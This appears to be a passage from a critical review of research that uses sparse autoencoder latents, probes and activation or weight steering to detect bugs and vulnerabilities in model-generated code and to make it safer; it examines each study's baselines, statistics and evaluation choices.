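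Tahimic and Cheng also tested the latent on the instruction-tuned version of the model, although the dictionary comes from the base model. They take the F1 of 0.772 as a sign that the latent still works after further training. This version passes 38.4% of the problems, so flagging every solution as faulty would give an F1 of 0.762. The latent beats that by only 0.010, and most of the drop from 0.821 follows from the higher pass rate.

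In this experiment, developers wouldn't need a latent to warn them of faulty code, since the prompt contains the tests and they could run them. A latent would be useful for problems without tests, but only if it beat simpler predictors, such as the length of the prompt, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, or a probe on the raw activation at the same token.

### Repairing programs by steering

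Tahimic and Cheng steered the model by adding the direction of the latent with the best separation score for correct programs. They chose the steering strength that repaired the most incorrect programs. At that strength, steering repaired 11 incorrect programs (4.04%) but broke 17 correct ones (14.66%), so the pass rate fell from 29.9% to 28.4%.

Some of the repairs were real. For the task of counting how often each character occurs in a string, the original program returned zero for every character, while the steered model wrote a loop that counts them. But the statistical test against the unsteered model is not very informative. At temperature 0 the unsteered model gives the same answer every time, so its repair rate is exactly zero and even a single repair would count as significant.

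A second experiment provides a more useful comparison, with an arbitrary latent. In it, they removed directions from the model's weights with the same edit that Vasson and colleagues used for variable roles. Removing a control latent, one that doesn't distinguish right from wrong programs, repaired 15 of the wrong ones (5.5%), more than deliberate steering did. Removing a direction isn't the same as adding one, but the result suggests that some failed programs are so close to working that almost any disturbance to the model can fix them.

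To limit the damage, Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when the alarm sounds. Suppose a share p of the steered programs would otherwise be wrong. At the rates they report, steering repairs more programs than it breaks only if

4.04p > 14.66(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 78%. Only 70% of the programs flagged by the alarm are wrong. The alarm spares just three right programs, so even if steering would have broken all three, 14 broken programs would remain against at most 11 repaired ones. Steering when the other latent is silent would come out slightly ahead. It would apply to 103 wrong programs and 20 right ones, and at the same rates it would repair about four and break about three.

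Removing the direction for correct programs had a much larger effect. It broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for the control, and the model often produced comments or nothing instead of working code. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code. The result supports this, but it doesn't show that the direction represents correctness. Removing a latent for starting to write code would have the same effect, and the tokens that the tested latent promotes are mainly spaces, tabs and comment marks. The control also came from layer 1 and the tested latent from layer 16, so a fairer comparison would use several layer 16 latents that fire as often as the tested one.

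The latent chosen for wrong programs clearly failed. The search set its steering strength to 287, compared with 29 for the other latent, and the steered model repeated the digit 8. Removing the latent fixed 2.2% of the wrong programs, fewer than removing the control did.

The researchers also measured attention from the last token of the prompt. Steering towards correct programs raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, and the researchers recommend giving models test examples rather than longer descriptions. This may be good advice, but changing the prompts and counting passed tests would check it directly. In the instruction-tuned model, the same steering repaired 2.93% of incorrect programs, or about 7 of 239.

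### Bugs and patches in Java

Melo and colleagues tested bug detection on finished code. They paired Java functions containing a known bug with their patched versions and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The data covers bugs in general, although the paper introduces the work as a way to find security flaws.

Their method ranks each latent by how much its activation changes between the two versions of a function:

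Δⱼ = average of |zⱼ(buggy) − zⱼ(patched)| over the training pairs

They gave the top latents to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so it can give high scores to the wrong latents. If a latent rises by 2 in half of the patches and falls by 2 in the other half, its Δ is 2, but it can't be used on its own to tell which version is buggy. A latent that always falls by 0.5 is more useful but has a Δ of only 0.5.

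The table gives the F1 scores that they highlight for each dataset. A fifth of each dataset served as the test set.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test functions | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java, bugs from recent commits | 90 | 36 | Gemma 2B | 0.89 |
| Defects4J, bugs from open-source projects | 488 | about 195 | GPT-2 Small | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, artificial bugs | 162 | about 65 | Gemma 2B | 0.67 |

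Half of the functions are buggy, so a classifier that labels every function buggy has an F1 of 0.667. The HumanEval result is therefore no better than this baseline, and the Defects4J result is a modest gain over it.

The main result of 0.89 is based on 36 functions. A classifier would get this score with 32 correct answers, for example, if it found 16 of the 18 bugs and raised two false alarms. The 95% interval for 32 out of 36 is about 75% to 96%. The researchers also tried every layer and several numbers of latents, and they don't describe a separate validation set for choosing among them. If they picked the best result on the test set, the reported score would be inflated. If twelve independent classifiers each had a true accuracy of 75%, the best of them would score about 87% on 36 functions. Classifiers for neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the actual inflation would be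 smaller.

Melo and colleagues split each dataset at random and don't say whether they kept the two versions of a function together. Their formula uses training pairs, which suggests that they did. Splitting the pairs would probably have lowered the scores, because a test function's near-copy in the training set would have the opposite label.

More seriously, Melo and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the raw activations. They compared the latents with classifiers based on word counts and with three smaller language models fine-tuned for the task, including GraphCodeBERT. On GitBug-Java, those language models had only 144 functions to learn from. If the classifier using latents did better, that could be because Gemma's activations contain useful information, with or without an SAE. Melo and colleagues also warn that the latents may reflect superficial patterns, citing the finding that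 SAEs trained on random transformers get good label scores too.

### What simple probes can do

The missing comparison matters because other studies have made it on many tasks. Lamsiyah and colleagues regard a prediction from latents as moderately supported if it holds on unseen data and there is a relevant baseline to compare it with. For a known target such as a bug, that baseline is a probe on the raw activations.

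Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) made this comparison on 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one statement implies another. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They selected latents by the absolute difference between the two classes' average activations. In the Java example, that difference would be 0 for the latent that changes in both directions and 0.5 for the one that always falls.

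To avoid choosing a winner on the test set, they picked the best of several raw-activation probes for each task by validation score and recorded its test score. They repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the candidates. If the latents had offered an advantage, the average test score would have risen. They selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average fell slightly.

Latents can't contain information that the activations lack, because the SAE computes them from the activations. They could still help a probe learn from little or poor data, by giving it a few meaningful inputs instead of thousands of numbers that each mix several meanings. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested probes with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, with classes of very unequal size, and with up to half the training labels wrong. Latents did not improve average performance in any of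 these conditions. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones on eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, much as they would if a bug detector were tested on a new project.

Kantamneni and Engels, who had first posted more positive results on LessWrong, later added a correction about probes that read a whole text instead of its last token. Taking the mean or maximum of each latent over all tokens improved the SAE probes, but most of their advantage disappeared when they were compared with a probe on raw activations that learns which tokens to attend to. This type of probe would be a good baseline for the Java task, since a bug can be anywhere in a function. The closest evidence on code is the study of variable roles by Vasson and colleagues, in which probes on activations beat probes on 64 latents.

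These results and similar ones on steering led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to announce that it would give SAE research a lower priority, according to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. They argue that the negative results all come from work in which researchers specified a concept beforehand, then tried to detect it or steer towards it. They think SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. Their main example uses news headlines and data on how much attention each one received. An SAE trained on representations of the headlines produces thousands of candidate concepts, and the ones that predict attention become hypotheses. These hypotheses outperformed those from other methods.

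Researchers can then check a concept found this way without the SAE, by labelling texts for it directly. Peng and colleagues see this as a safeguard, because a latent that misses half of the cases can still lead people to the right idea. The procedure suits code particularly well. One of the Java latents fires strongly where a function joins strings to build a database address, and the function wrongly adds a slash even when the database name is missing. A researcher could hypothesise from this that bugs are common where code joins optional strings, then use a parser to count such places in buggy and patched functions from other projects. If the hypothesis held, the result would be a rule for a static analyser, which needs no language model.

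Neither Melo and colleagues nor Tahimic and Cheng took this further step. Both teams set out to predict a known label, the kind of task on which SAEs have done worst. Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers consider such tasks the most important ones. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the critics themselves separate the case for further SAE research from the belief that today's SAEs are great.

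### Training a dictionary to find vulnerabilities

A more recent approach gives the SAE the labels during training. Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that an ordinary SAE is likely to discard signs of a security flaw because they are faint and rare. This agrees with the frequency rule for dictionaries, under which a latent survives only if it removes enough error often enough. Their method adds a classifier that reads the latents, and trains both together to minimise

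reconstruction loss + λ × sparsity term + γ × classification loss

The classification loss rewards latents that separate vulnerable functions from safe ones, even if they contribute little to reconstruction. The language model stays unchanged. The researchers train a separate SAE on each layer, using the activation at the last token of each function, and look for the layer where the two classes are easiest to separate.

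Shan and colleagues tested the method on three collections of real vulnerabilities, after removing training functions that closely resembled test functions. They mainly report MCC and balanced accuracy, because vulnerable functions are rare. Their PrimeVul test set has 44 safe functions for every vulnerable one. A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.04 there, compared with 0.82 on MBPP, so an F1 score means little without the failure rate.

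They report MCC gains of up to 319% and say that a 7-billion-parameter model with their method beats models with 34 billion parameters. Depending on the starting point, a 319% gain could mean a rise from 0.10 to 0.42 or from 0.02 to 0.08. They also claim positive transfer across 13 programming languages but advise caution about the rarer ones. The Rust test set, for example, has 12 samples, and only one is vulnerable.

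Their explanation of why detection is difficult is questionable. They measure the vulnerability signal as the difference between the average activations of vulnerable and safe functions, and find that in deep layers it is less than 5% as long as the overall average. But a constant average doesn't interfere with a classifier. If vulnerable functions had the activation (100, 0.5) and safe ones (100, −0.5), the difference would be only 1% as long as the average, yet the second number would separate the classes perfectly. A signal is hard to read when activations also vary in its direction for other reasons.

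The method also loses much of the appeal of SAEs, because each combination of model and dataset needs its own SAEs and there is no general dictionary to reuse. For Llama 3.1 8B, such an SAE has about 65,000 latents, while the PrimeVul training set has 9,157 functions with one activation each. With more latents than examples, some latents may memorise individual functions. The result is best understood as a supervised classifier with a sparse layer, and the natural comparison is a probe trained with the same labels on the raw activations of the same layer.

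### Steering towards secure code without an SAE

Several recent methods make models write safer code by changing activations or weights directly. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* introduces DuoSteer, which steers individual attention heads. The researchers collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs written by Llama 3.1 8B, and used the static analyser CodeQL to tell them apart.

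To find which heads matter, the researchers set one head's output to zero at a time and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the safe program in a pair. They also ranked the heads by how accurately a probe on each one separates safe from vulnerable code. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (correlations between −0.07 and 0.02). For each type of flaw, the head with the largest effect on the model's preference ranked between 64th and 249th of the 256 heads tested by probe accuracy.

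Selecting latents could have the same problem. *Steering LLMs?* describes an SAE's encoder as the part that detects and its decoder as the part that generates. Tahimic and Cheng chose steering latents by when the encoder activates them, which doesn't show what the latents' decoder directions do.

Steering towards safe code alone often produced programs that no longer did their job. DuoSteer therefore adds a second vector, the average difference between safe programs that work and safe programs that don't. With z as a head's output and σ as its normal spread, the edit is

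z′ = z + α₁v₁/σ + α₂v₂/σ

where v₁ is the safety vector and v₂ the correctness vector. Each vector applies only at the heads with the most influence on that property. The table gives the results on new problems, with CodeQL detecting flaws and GPT-4.1 judging whether a program does what the problem asks.

| Type of flaw | Vulnerable, before | After | Correct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
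| Path traversal | 32.9% | 30.0% | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 3.9% | 90.2% | 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 37.2% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 60.8% |
| Unsafe loading of data | 64.7% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 94.1% |

The paper reports that the vulnerability rate fell by an average of 26.9 percentage points and correctness rose by an average of 7.5. The figures in the table give the same rise in correctness but a drop of 26.1 in the vulnerability rate. Two types of flaw account for most of the drop, and the average drop for the other three is about 5 points. Each type has only 51 to 70 test problems, so the increase for certificate checks is a single program.

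The researchers chose the number of heads and the steering strengths on the test problems themselves, and they present these results as the best the method can achieve. With settings chosen on separate data, DuoSteer still beat the unsteered model on four of the five types. Warning the model in the prompt about typical mistakes also made its code safer in most cases, but often made the code much less likely to be correct. For unsafe loading of data, the warnings cut the vulnerability rate to 11.8% and the share of correct programs to 15.7%.

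The paper combines the two goals by multiplying the share of correct programs by the share of safe ones. The product can mislead because it doesn't measure how many programs are both. If half of the programs are correct and half are safe, the product is 25%, but the share that are both could be anything from 0% to 50%.

Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, count the programs that are secure and functional at once. Their method, SecVecCoder, changes the model's weights, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of generating code. They fine-tune one copy of a model on secure programs and another on vulnerable versions of the same programs. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives two task vectors, τ₁ for secure code and τ₀ for vulnerable code, and the final model has the weights

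W′ = W + τ₁ − θτ₀

where θ sets how strongly to suppress vulnerable code. This works best if the two vectors point in different directions. Ordinary fine-tuning made them similar, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.77, presumably because both copies mainly learned to write programs like those in the training set. The researchers therefore used a training method that concentrates on the tokens where the secure and vulnerable versions differ. It gave similarities of −0.52 to −0.73 in four of the six models and close to zero in the other two.

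SecVecCoder needed just 803 pairs of programs in Python, C and C++. It raised the share of programs that were both secure and functional by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points, depending on the model. It also helped with types of flaw absent from the training data. However, the main test has only 17 programming tasks, so the gains could differ for other kinds of code.

Both methods depend on how well one direction works for different flaws. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) studies this in programs that misuse cryptographic functions. It finds that activations change differently between the faulty and repaired versions depending on the type of mistake, but the changes also share a common direction. Its steering experiment adds that direction while a model writes new programs, with 30 attempts at each of 200 prompts. Repeated attempts make it easier to distinguish the effect of steering from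 chance than a single answer to each of 51 problems does.

None of these methods uses an SAE, and nobody seems to have compared them with one on the same task. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 9,342 pairs of programs and the Llama Scope dictionaries for the base version of the model already provide most of what a comparison needs. Researchers could rank latents by how much switching each one off reduces the model's preference for the safe program, then steer with the best of them. The main baseline would be steering with the average difference between safe and vulnerable activations at the same layer, and random latents would serve as a control. Each method should be scored by the share of programs that pass their tests and contain no detected flaw, measured on problems not used to choose the latents or the steering strength.
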